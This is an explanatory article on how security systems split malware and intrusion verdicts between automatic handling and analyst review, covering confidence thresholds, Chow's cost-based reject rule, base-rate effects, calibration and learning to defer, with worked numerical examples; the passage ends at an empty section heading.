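# Sorting malware verdicts by classifier confidence: automatic handling, analyst review and the risk of false acceptance

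## How a security system divides verdicts between machines and analysts

Malware is software that harms the computer it runs on or the person who uses it. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Older antivirus products compared each file with a list of known samples. Current ones also use classifiers, which are statistical models trained on large collections of labelled files to give a verdict of malicious or benign on files outside those collections. Other tools monitor networks, accounts and running machines, and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. In larger organisations, those alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them and responds.

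*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) cites figures from the antivirus company Kaspersky, which blocked over 14 million attacks involving mobile malware, adware or unwanted software in 2025. Kaspersky also found 815,735 new malicious installation packages that year, more than 2,200 a day. Analysts can study only a small fraction of such files by hand. Most verdicts therefore follow an automatic path and take effect without human review, while a minority follow a review path and wait for an analyst. The classifier's confidence, the score it attaches to its own verdict, usually determines the path.

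### One file, from arrival to outcome

When an employee downloads a program that the company's security software has never scanned, the software first turns the file into numbers, called features. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) represents a Windows program as 2,381 numbers, which describe such things as its header, the functions it imports, the text strings inside it and how often each byte value occurs. The software can extract these features without running the program. The classifier then combines them into a single score, say from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious).

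The system compares the score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower one, the file opens as usual. If it is above the upper one, the software blocks the file or quarantines it by moving it to a locked folder where it cannot run. If it is between the two, the system gives no verdict and sends the file for review, which researchers call rejection or abstention. Coverage is the share of files that the system decides automatically. Moving the thresholds apart lowers coverage and, if the score is reliable, leaves fewer errors among the automatic verdicts. Where to set them depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

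*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026), which proposes a detector built from several AI agents, states this rule explicitly and adds a condition. The detector labels a file malicious only if its score is above the upper threshold, and benign only if its score is below the lower one. Both verdicts also require the same minimum level of agreement in the agents' evidence. All other files go to human analysts.

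Commercial products divide verdicts more crudely. In Arctic Wolf's *Unsafe and abnormal files*, a file scoring 60 to 100 is "unsafe" and one scoring 1 to 59 is "abnormal". Under Arctic Wolf's *Device policy* settings, a customer can turn on automatic quarantine for unsafe files and then choose whether to extend it to abnormal ones. Extending it lowers the quarantine threshold from 60 to 1.

An uncertain file often goes through more automated checks before an analyst sees it. In Microsoft's description of its Defender antivirus, small models on the user's computer check the file first. If they reach no clear verdict, the computer sends metadata about the file to a cloud service, which often responds within milliseconds. If the metadata isn't enough for a verdict, the service can request the file itself, scan it and run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage. Depending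 on the settings, the file is either blocked until the cloud service returns a verdict or allowed to open during the analysis.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one file through automated analysis. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new ransomware program disguised as an update to the Flash media player. The first cloud models rated it suspicious, but not suspicious enough to block. The antivirus software locked the file and uploaded it, and within seconds a neural network classified it as malware with a probability of 81.6%. The default threshold for blocking was 90%, so the software let the file run. Meanwhile, a sandbox recorded what the program did to a machine, and a model that used those observations raised the score to 90.7%. The service blocked the file at 11:31, when a tenth customer downloaded it, but the previous nine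 had already lost their files.

The classifier's verdict on Bad Rabbit was right from the start. The nine victims were infected because the default setting let files in the middle band through after a few seconds. Microsoft points out that a customer who had chosen a more aggressive setting could have avoided infection. Other scanners, as Herzog and colleagues note, quarantine a risky file until an analyst has vetted it. Legitimate programs then wait in the same queue.

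### Closing an alert, isolating a machine

Intrusion alerts go through the same three-way split, but the automatic actions differ. The system closes alerts at the benign end. At the malicious end, it may isolate a machine, cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can neither control it nor move on to others.

In Microsoft's system, an alert can start an automated investigation, which gives each piece of evidence one of three verdicts: malicious, suspicious, or no threats found. On devices with the setting Microsoft recommends, the software acts on malicious items automatically but waits for approval before acting on suspicious ones. If the investigation finds no threat, the software takes no action, and for email it resolves the alert automatically. Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* also lists more cautious settings. One requires approval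 for every action, and another requires it for malicious files only if they are in an operating-system folder, where a wrong deletion could presumably do the most harm.

Isolating a computer is the more drastic step, and the argument for automating it is speed. In a case that Microsoft published about its customer QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file and two detection engines fired within the same second. The system decided to isolate the computer 102 seconds later and had finished after 128 seconds, before any analyst had acted. Microsoft chose this case as a success story, but the timings do show how fast a human reviewer would have to be to match the system. The isolation is time-limited, and staff can lift it.

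Microsoft says that containment actions need a confidence of 99% or more, by which it means the share of a detector's past alerts in real use that turned out to be attacks. Bad Rabbit's 81.6%, by contrast, was a model's score for one file. A detector with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular machine, and the record covers only the cases where the detector fired.

### Counting the errors

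By convention "positive" means malicious, which gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is malware that the system flags, and a false positive is a harmless file that it flags. A true negative is a harmless file that it passes. A false negative is malware that it passes. Three rates summarise these counts:

- Recall is the share of all malware that the system flags: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.
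- The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless files that it flags: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malware: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of malware and harmless files, but recall and the false-positive rate do not, because recall is measured only on malware and the false-positive rate only on harmless files. For example, if a system receives 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 990 correct detections and 999 false positives, a precision of about 50%.

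| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,989 | 998,011 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,989 files the system flags, 999 are harmless, so about half of its detections are wrong, even though it catches nearly all the malware and wrongly flags only one harmless file in a thousand. Harmless files are so numerous that even this small share is about as many files as all the malware. To reach a precision of 99% at the same recall, the system would have to produce no more than about ten false positives a day, a false-positive rate near 0.001%.

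In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that when intrusions are rare, even an accurate detector can produce a large share of false alarms. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, just 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure drops to 58%. False alarms are still a problem. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

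Axelsson also noticed that the same arithmetic makes benign verdicts look accurate even when a system flags nothing. In the table, 998,001 of the 998,011 passed files are harmless, so a benign verdict is right 99.999% of the time. But a system that flagged nothing would still be right about 99.9% of the files it passed. High accuracy on passed files is therefore almost no evidence that the system can find malware.

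### False acceptance

A false acceptance is a wrong verdict that takes effect without review. It can be a false clearance, in which the system passes malware or closes the alert on a real attack, or a false block, in which it deletes harmless software or isolates a machine that had nothing wrong with it. When an analyst reviews a false positive, the error takes up some of the analyst's time, but on the automatic path the same error disables a working program.

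The literature has no settled name for false acceptance. Yumlembam and colleagues call it "incorrect acceptance" and count it alongside correct acceptance, correct rejection and incorrect rejection of verdicts. Herzog and colleagues use the term "silent failures", and *Quantifiable Uncertainty* uses "Confident Wrongness". All three terms cover both malware judged harmless and harmless files judged malicious, so a low rate of incorrect acceptance can hide a high error rate on malware if most files are harmless.

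The two kinds of error also differ in how likely anyone is to notice them. The owner of a blocked program tends to complain, and Microsoft lets staff undo a quarantine or an isolation. A false clearance produces no complaint. According to BlackBerry's *Cylance score*, a guide to the same family of scores that Arctic Wolf uses, files that score as safe do not appear in the administrator's console.

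If analysts checked all 1,989 flagged files in the table above and made no mistakes, there would be no false blocks, and coverage would still be 99.8%. But the ten pieces of malware among the passed files would still get through. To catch them, the system would also have to send analysts some files that look benign, and it would need a score that picks out the right ones from nearly a million.

### Why a high score can be wrong

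A score of 0.9, which people tend to read as a 90% chance of being right, has that meaning only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct verdicts. Nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should then be right. Some scores do not have the form of a probability. BlackBerry's scale runs from −1,000 for the most dangerous files to 1,000, and Arctic Wolf rates threats from 1 to 100.

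Calibration holds for a particular mix of files. EMBER, a collection that many researchers use, contains 750,000 harmless and 800,000 malicious files according to Yumlembam and colleagues, which is close to an even split. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on an evenly split collection, nine of every ten files that score 0.9 are malicious. If the same classifier is used on the stream from the table, which has 999 harmless files for each malicious one, and nothing else changes, there are nine malicious files for every 999 harmless ones at that score. A file scoring 0.9 then has a chance of under 1% of being malicious. An operator who knows the true mix can correct for this, but many do not know it.

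Calibration is also not enough for sorting verdicts. Herzog and colleagues describe a classifier that assigns every verdict the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help choose which files an analyst should see. The order of the scores matters most for the three-way split, because wrong verdicts need lower confidence than right ones.

That order is least reliable under distribution shift, when the files a classifier meets in use differ from those it learned from. Researchers call shift that develops over time concept drift. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, and ordinary software changes too. Yumlembam and colleagues trained a combined model on EMBER and tested it on a collection with many packed programs, whose contents have been compressed or disguised. Recall fell from 99.56% on EMBER's own test files to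 71.22%. The exact drop is uncertain because the precision, recall and F1 score (which combines the other two) reported for the packed files are inconsistent with one another, but accuracy fell by a similar amount.

A classifier can miss more malware without becoming less confident. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* describes a new variant of the LockBit ransomware that MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, scored as benign with 99.2% confidence. No sensible confidence threshold would have sent that file to an analyst. The paper's own system did send it, because its agents disagreed about the evidence, but a single case picked by the developers is weak evidence of how often this works. An operator has few ways to notice such errors, since files in live use arrive without labels. The methods for measuring uncertainty all try to provide a warning that the raw score lacks.

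### What an analyst does with a rejected file

Some evidence supports having analysts review the uncertain files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) found that high uncertainty was associated with its models' errors and, for some models, with malware from families absent from the training data. An analyst who starts with the least certain files should therefore find more mistakes than one who picks at random.

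Analyst review is slow. An analyst may run the file in a sandbox and watch which files it creates, which settings it changes and which addresses it contacts. This takes minutes at best, and some malware stays idle when it detects a sandbox. Yumlembam and colleagues also mention inspecting suspicious calls to the operating system, reverse engineering, and comparison with threat intelligence, the shared records of known attacks and the tools behind them. Reverse engineering means working out from the machine code what a program would do, and it can take days for a well-disguised program. Alerts may also pass from one analyst to another, because SOCs commonly work in tiers. Ndichu and colleagues describe a first tier that sorts alerts, a second that investigates the ones worth pursuing, and a third that handles forensics and hunts for threats that raised no alert.

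At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,989 flagged files in the table would take 331 hours, or a full working day for 41 analysts, and half of that time would be spent on harmless files. In their main simulation, Herzog and colleagues set the review quota at 400 apps a month, while monthly arrivals ranged from about 1,700 to 5,600. When more uncertain files arrive than a team can review, either the queue grows or someone narrows the middle band, which returns uncertain files to automatic handling.

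## How the costs of error set the thresholds

The right width for the middle band depends on what each outcome costs. A missed piece of ransomware can cost a company far more than a harmless program blocked by mistake, and both usually cost more than a few minutes of an analyst's time. The standard way to turn these costs into thresholds comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow's paper with the first cost-based model of rejection.

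### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that a file is malicious, given everything the classifier knows about it. The system has three options:

- Clearing the file costs nothing if it is harmless and M if it is malicious, so the expected cost is p × M.
- Blocking it costs nothing if it is malicious and B if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B.
- Review costs a fixed sum R, as long as the analyst always reaches the right verdict.

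The system should take the option with the lowest expected cost. Clearing costs less than review when p × M < R, which means p < R/M. Blocking costs less than review when (1 − p) × B < R, which means p > 1 − R/B. Between those two values, review costs least.

In the simplest version, both errors cost 1, review costs c, and the thresholds are c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier decides only if p is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

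A review zone exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one, which requires R/M + R/B to be less than 1. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's rule to unequal costs and derives a condition of the same form. When R is too large to meet this condition, the system should send no files to analysts, block every file with p above B/(B + M) and clear the rest.

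### A worked example

If a review costs 20, a miss costs 10,000 and a false block costs 400, in any currency, the system should clear files with a malware probability below 20/10,000 = 0.002 and block files with one above 1 − 20/400 = 0.95.

The lower threshold is strict enough that a file with only a 1% chance of being malicious still goes to an analyst. A review costs 20, while clearing the file has an expected cost of 100 and blocking it 396. At the other end, a file with a 97% chance of being malicious is blocked without review, because blocking it has an expected cost of only 12.

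With these error costs, the review zone disappears once a review costs about 385. A quick check costs far less than that, but a thorough one costs more. *MOTIF* (2021) reports that fully analysing a new malware sample can take an analyst ten hours on average. If 20 pays for ten minutes, ten hours cost 1,200, which is more than any single verdict in this example is worth. A full analysis can still be worth the cost if it helps the company recognise related files later, but Chow's rule leaves out that benefit because it covers only the current file.

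### When analysts make mistakes

Now suppose that analysts wrongly clear 17% of the malware they review but never condemn a harmless file. The 17% is an assumption, and measured error rates vary with the task. Each review now has an expected cost of 20 + 0.17 × 10,000 × p, or 20 + 1,700p, and both thresholds move:

- Clearing is cheaper than review when 10,000p < 20 + 1,700p, which gives p < 20/8,300, or about 0.0024.
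- Blocking is cheaper than review when 400(1 − p) < 20 + 1,700p, which gives p > 380/2,100, or about 0.18.

The clearing threshold hardly changes because review still catches 83% of the malware, so it is worth only a little less than before. The blocking threshold falls sharply because every malicious file sent to review now has a 17% chance of getting through. These misses add an average cost of 1,700 per malicious file reviewed, over four times the cost of a false block. For a file that is equally likely to be malicious or harmless, blocking costs 200 on average and review costs 870.

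Analysts' false alarms mostly affect the clearing threshold. If the same analysts also label 5% of harmless files as malware, each harmless file they review costs an extra 20 on average. Nearly all files near the clearing threshold are harmless, so that threshold doubles to about 0.0048, while the blocking threshold falls only slightly, to 0.17.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a similar case mathematically. In the model, the detection system catches 98.4% of attacks, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. When analysts can review only 12% of alerts, the combined system stops 97.1% of attacks. When they review every alert, it stops only 88.5%, although the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%.

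More review can therefore mean more missed attacks, but may still be worthwhile. In a stream of a million events with 1,000 attacks, full review would miss 86 more attacks and avoid about 119,000 false alarms. At the costs in the worked example, if each false alarm leads to a block, the extra misses would add 860,000 to the total cost, while the avoided blocks would save over 47 million. Analysts' errors do the most harm among files that the system already rates as almost certainly malicious.

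### Probabilities close to zero

A clearing threshold of 0.002 makes sense only if the classifier's small probabilities are accurate. In the earlier example of a million files a day, one file in 1,000 was malicious, so the average p is 0.001, and a file with just twice the average p reaches the threshold for review.

If the classifier scores a group of files at 0.001 but 1% of them are malicious, the system will clear them at an expected cost of 100 per file, when a review would have cost 20. An error of the same size matters much less at the top of the scale. If a group of files scores 0.96 but only 95.1% of them are malicious, blocking costs 19.6 per file instead of 16, which is still less than the cost of a review.

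The mismatch described earlier, between the evenly split training collection and the million-file stream, also shifts both thresholds when they are expressed as raw scores. A true probability of 0.002 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.67, and one of 0.95 to about 0.99995. An operator who blocked every file with a raw score above 0.95 would block some files with only a 2% chance of being malicious.

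Even if an auditor finds no malware in a random sample of cleared files, the sample must include about 1,500 files to show with 95% confidence that the true share of malware among cleared files is below 0.002. At 20 per review, that costs 30,000, and the result holds only if the auditor misses no malware in the sample.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative based on the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The operator picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost on labelled data. This method doesn't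 need probability estimates, but in malware detection the clearing threshold would depend on the few malicious files that happen to score lowest.

However, the classifier does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold a file is on. With thresholds of 0.002 and 0.95, the rule treats a file the same way whether its true probability is 0.3 or 0.6.

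### When there are only so many reviews

A fixed price of 20 implies that the company can buy as many reviews as it likes. Most teams instead have a fixed number of hours. Their best policy is to review the files for which a review saves the most, compared with the cheaper of the two automatic actions, and to stop when the hours run out. That is equivalent to raising the price of review until the number of files in the middle band matches the quota. With perfect analysts and the same error costs as before, the thresholds move as follows:

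| Effective price of a review | Clear below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 385 or more | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The difference between the effective price and 20 is the value to the company of one more review, which a manager could compare with the cost of hiring. The effective price also rises on busy days, so thresholds that suit a quiet Sunday will overfill the review queue on a Monday.

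As the quota shrinks, the band narrows around 0.038 rather than 0.5. Reviewing a file with a 4% chance of being malicious saves 364, while reviewing one with an even chance saves 180, because blocking it would have cost only 200. When a miss costs this much more than a false block, the files the classifier is most uncertain about are not the most useful ones to review.

An operator can also set the thresholds to fit a review quota. *MOBA* (2019) describes a model by Pietraszek that caps the share of rejected cases and minimises the cost of the remaining errors. The model requires the costs of the two kinds of error but not the cost of a review.

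A common figure for the quota is 80 files a day. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues used it as the review budget for an experiment in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), but they did not survey companies. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of how to reject malware verdicts when files have changed since training, attributes to them the estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. At ten minutes each, 80 reviews would keep two analysts busy and cover 4% of the 1,989 files flagged each day in the earlier example. A security vendor receives far more files. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, by Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, puts the intake of a single company at over a million unique files a day.

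An experiment by Miller and colleagues shows how much a small daily quota of analyst reviews can improve malware detection. They used 1.1 million programs submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. They retrained their classifier every week and compared its detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It caught 72% of the malware without reviews, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80 a day, after which further reviews added little. The researchers simulated the reviewer by looking up labels based on much later antivirus scans. When they made the reviewer miss 10% of malware and label 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell to 82%.

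These reviews supplied labels for training the next version of the classifier, a benefit that Chow's rule leaves out. Miller and colleagues sent the reviewer the highest-scoring files that neither the antivirus products nor the classifier had confidently marked as malicious. Together with two other refinements, this caught 17 percentage points more malware, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, than the usual method of reviewing the files closest to the decision boundary. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for intrusion alerts, choosing some because they score close to the operating threshold and others because they score high.

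### The cost of waiting

Review also takes time, and the cost of the delay depends on what happens to the file in the meantime. If the system holds the file, users of harmless programs have to wait. If each hour of waiting costs such a user 10, the queue is four hours long and analysts make no errors, the clearing threshold triples to 0.006, while the blocking threshold falls only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.944.

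If the system lets a file run while it waits for review, as in the Bad Rabbit case, the delay helps the attacker. If half of all malicious files do their full damage before an analyst reaches them, review prevents only half of the misses, so a slow analyst is no better than one who misses half the malware. The clearing threshold then rises to 0.004 and the blocking threshold drops to 0.07.

The order in which analysts handle incidents matters when queues are long. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) reports that large security operations centers often face hundreds of active incidents a day and commonly work through them in order of arrival. An urgent incident then waits as long as a trivial one that arrived at the same time.

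A miss also does more harm the longer it goes undetected. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. If the system closes an alert about a real attack, the attacker may therefore have months to move through the network, and a realistic estimate of the cost of a miss has to include the damage done in that time.

### Different machines, different thresholds

A company that uses one pair of thresholds for all its machines treats every machine as equally valuable. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) defines the cost of rejection as a function of the individual case, and the costs of a miss and a false block can be defined the same way.

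A domain controller is the server that checks log-ins for a whole network. If a missed attack there costs 500,000, a mistaken isolation costs 50,000 and an analyst review costs 20, review is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is between 0.00004 and 0.9996. For a spare test laptop, where the two errors cost 2,000 and 40, the range is only 0.01 to 0.5. These figures are invented, and real false blocks have caused anything from a few minutes' annoyance to outages across many organisations. The example still shows why a company might reasonably isolate a laptop automatically on evidence that would only prompt an analyst review for the server.

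How widely a file has spread matters for the same reason. If a program is installed on 100 machines, a wrong verdict may cause the same damage 100 times, while one review covers all of them. In the worked example, the review zone for such a program would run from 0.00002 to 0.9995.

### Budgets of false positives

Many operators can't quantify the harm of a false block but can say how many they would tolerate. In *Increasing the effectiveness of threat detection*, Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova (2026) built a three-zone policy around that tolerance. The policy sends the middle band to a sandbox.

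The researchers split the training files into parts and scored each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model scored a file it had learned from. They then set the upper threshold so that no more than K harmless files would be blocked. To imitate a change in incoming malware, they trained the classifier on malware from one source and tested it on malware from another.

With K set at 8, a classifier trained on malware from the VxHeaven collection automatically blocked 82.3% of the malware from VirusTotal and none of the harmless test files. It sent 20.9% of all files to the sandbox. An earlier version of the policy, whose thresholds were meant to let no malware into the clear zone, had blocked 54.1% and sent 48.0% to the sandbox. The two versions used different classifiers, which may account for part of the improvement.

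With K set at 2, the new policy blocked 96.7% of the malware and one harmless file. The paper's final comparison covers settings with at most one false positive on the test files, which suggests that the test results influenced the choice of K.

The test contained only 119 harmless files, so a single false block changes the measured false-block rate by 0.84 percentage points. Abedlhussain and Lyapuntsova calculate that zero false blocks among 119 files is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.05%. In a stream of a million mostly harmless files a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 false blocks daily.

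The sandbox figures are even harder to apply to other file streams. In both tests, the number of files sent to the sandbox equals the number not blocked, so the policy cleared nothing automatically. The workload looked manageable only because about 96% of the test files were malware. In a stream where 99.9% of files are harmless, the same settings would send nearly every file to the sandbox. The experiment supports using a budget to set the blocking threshold, but it does not test automatic clearing.

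### Calibrated thresholds on UNSW-NB15

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) set a threshold for intrusion alerts from explicit costs. It used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic, and treated each record as an alert that an analyst must either escalate or close. Closing an attack had a cost of 10, and escalating a harmless alert had a cost of 1. With only two options, these costs give a single threshold on the probability of attack, 1/(1 + 10) = 0.0909.

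The study compared three rules for escalating alerts, using two classifiers. The first rule escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 0.5, and the second those with a raw score of at least 0.7. The third applied the cost-based threshold to calibrated probabilities.

| Classifier | Escalate from | Attacks closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5, raw | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
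| Logistic regression | 0.7, raw | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0909, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5, raw | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7, raw | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 0.0909, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost-based rule cut the total cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, but it raised false alarms by roughly 50% in each case. The rule also had a safety feature meant to escalate highly uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even if they fell below the threshold. This feature can never have changed a decision, because that whole range is well above the threshold of 0.0909.

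Calibration and the threshold changed together, so the table does not show how much each contributed. Chowdhury and Tanvir also found that costs rose quickly when they raised the threshold on the calibrated probabilities, which suggests that the low threshold accounted for much of the reduction in costs.

Attacks were also far more common in the test data, which held at least 32,490 of them, than they are among the daily alerts of a real SOC. In a real SOC, a well-calibrated classifier would therefore score far more alerts below 0.0909 and close them.

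The 0.7 rule represents an analyst who trusts a displayed confidence score too much. The simulation assumes this behaviour, and no analysts took part. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 40 participants to test the assumption on people, but left it for future work.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to analyst review, and the 17% example assumes the analyst is equally likely to be wrong about every file. Real analysts are better at some files than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by adding a second model, the router, which compares the classifier's expected error with the analyst's expected error on that kind of file. The router then either accepts the classifier's verdict or passes the file to an analyst. A doubtful file stays on the automatic path if analysts tend to do even worse with files like it.

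*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to alerts. Four classifiers together give each alert one of five priorities, from critical to normal. A router then accepts the priority or defers the alert to an analyst, and learns by trial and error from the analyst's answers. The router scores nothing for accepting a priority and loses 5 points for deferring an alert whose priority was right. For deferring a misjudged alert, it gains 9 points if the alert turns out to be critical and 1 point if it turns out to be normal.

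These points imply thresholds much like Chow's. Leaving aside the effect on later rewards, it is better to defer a critical alert once the chance that its priority is wrong exceeds 5/14, or about 36%. For a normal alert, the threshold is 83%. Under this scheme, an unnecessary review counts more than half as much as a misjudged critical alert, whereas in the worked example a review counted one five-hundredth as much as a miss.

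Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks with an average of 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. A review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. On UNSW-NB15, the classifiers alone were right about 84.1% of critical alerts. A simple confidence rule, which deferred an alert unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed, raised this to 86.4%, and the learned router raised it to 97.7%. As the router learned, its deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour, so it also needed less of the analyst's time.

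On a second collection, CICIDS2017, the router gave the right priority to every critical alert it processed, but it processed only 63% of them before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the classifiers' priorities, which were right 62.4% of the time, so accuracy across all critical alerts was about 86%. In a separate count of errors on this collection, the classifiers labelled 21 critical alerts as normal. The confidence rule corrected none of them, while the router left no critical alert with the wrong priority.

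The simulated analyst was always correct because the program took its answers from the collection's labels. The study therefore shows that a router can learn where the classifiers fail and direct scarce review time there, but it does not test whether a router can learn where analysts fail. Jalalvand and colleagues leave that to future work. Their system also stores every analyst's decision and applies it automatically to later alerts with the same features, even if the classifiers disagree. They warn that if an analyst wrongly marks an attack as normal, the system will give every matching alert the same priority without further review.

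## How uncertainty is measured and what can be guaranteed

The thresholds in the previous section apply to the true probability p that a file is malware, but a classifier's score is only an estimate of p. An operator can correct the score, compare the scores of several classifiers, or check how unusual the file is. Some of these methods have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees cover less than they seem to.

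### The classifier's own probability

A neural network typically combines a file's features into a single number z, the logit, which is positive when the evidence points to malware. It then converts z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.953 and a logit of −3 gives 0.047. With more than two classes, a similar formula called softmax gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The classifier's confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

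This score requires no extra computation, and it is useful when most errors occur near the decision boundary. But the formula returns a value near 0 or 1 whenever z is far from zero, even if the training data contained nothing like the file.

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested whether a small neural network that classifies network traffic would abstain on unfamiliar attacks, by removing one family of attacks at a time from its training data. When the neural network was set to abstain if its highest probability was below 0.5, it abstained on an average of 37.5% of the unfamiliar attacks in UNSW-NB15, but on almost none of those in CICIDS2017. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased the figures to 97.3% and 17.8%, so a threshold that works for one network's traffic can fail for another's. On CICIDS2017, the neural network labelled most of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic with near-total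 confidence.

### Recalibration

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 800 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.99 and 97% are correct, while another 200 have an average confidence of 0.80 and 60% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056.

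A low ECE does not make a clearing threshold safe. The serious mistake from the earlier example, a score of 0.001 for files with a true malware rate of 1%, would add at most 0.009 to the ECE. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the ECE also depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every logit by the same number T before converting it to a probability:

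p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The operator picks the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled files kept out of training. With T = 2, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.818 instead of 0.953. The order of the files stays the same, so a team that reviews the 80 least certain files each day would still review the same 80. But recalibration matters when the threshold comes from costs, as in Chow's rule. On UNSW-NB15, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Santillana's attack-family verdicts from 0.098 to 0.050 without changing any of them.

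Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the malware rate among labelled files with similar scores, but never lets the rate fall as the score rises. If four groups of 100 files, in order of increasing score, contain 1, 12, 8 and 90 malicious files, the middle two are in the wrong order. The method merges them, and the calibrated probabilities become 0.01, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90. The merged files now share one probability, so they can no longer be ranked against each other by calibrated score. The lowest probability is also hard to estimate, because at a malware rate of 0.002, a group of 1,000 files contains only about two malicious ones.

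Yumlembam and colleagues used isotonic regression to calibrate a model built from decision trees and temperature scaling to calibrate a neural network. Both methods rescale existing scores and can't add information to them. Santillana recalibrated Kitsune, an older intrusion detector, and got a respectable expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. But a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless event only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

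Recalibration also depends on the labelled files resembling future ones. When Santillana mixed traffic from all days of CICIDS2017 in both training and test data, the classifiers' ECE was at most 0.001. When the test traffic was more recent than the training traffic, the ECE rose to between 0.39 and 0.45. On the hardest day, an isotonic correction based on earlier traffic reduced the ECE only from 0.553 to 0.549.

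Correcting for a changed share of attacks also failed. The estimated share was at most 4%, but the true share was 55.5%. Such corrections assume that only the share of attacks has changed and that attacks look the same as before, but the later traffic included port scans, a type of attack absent from the training data.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

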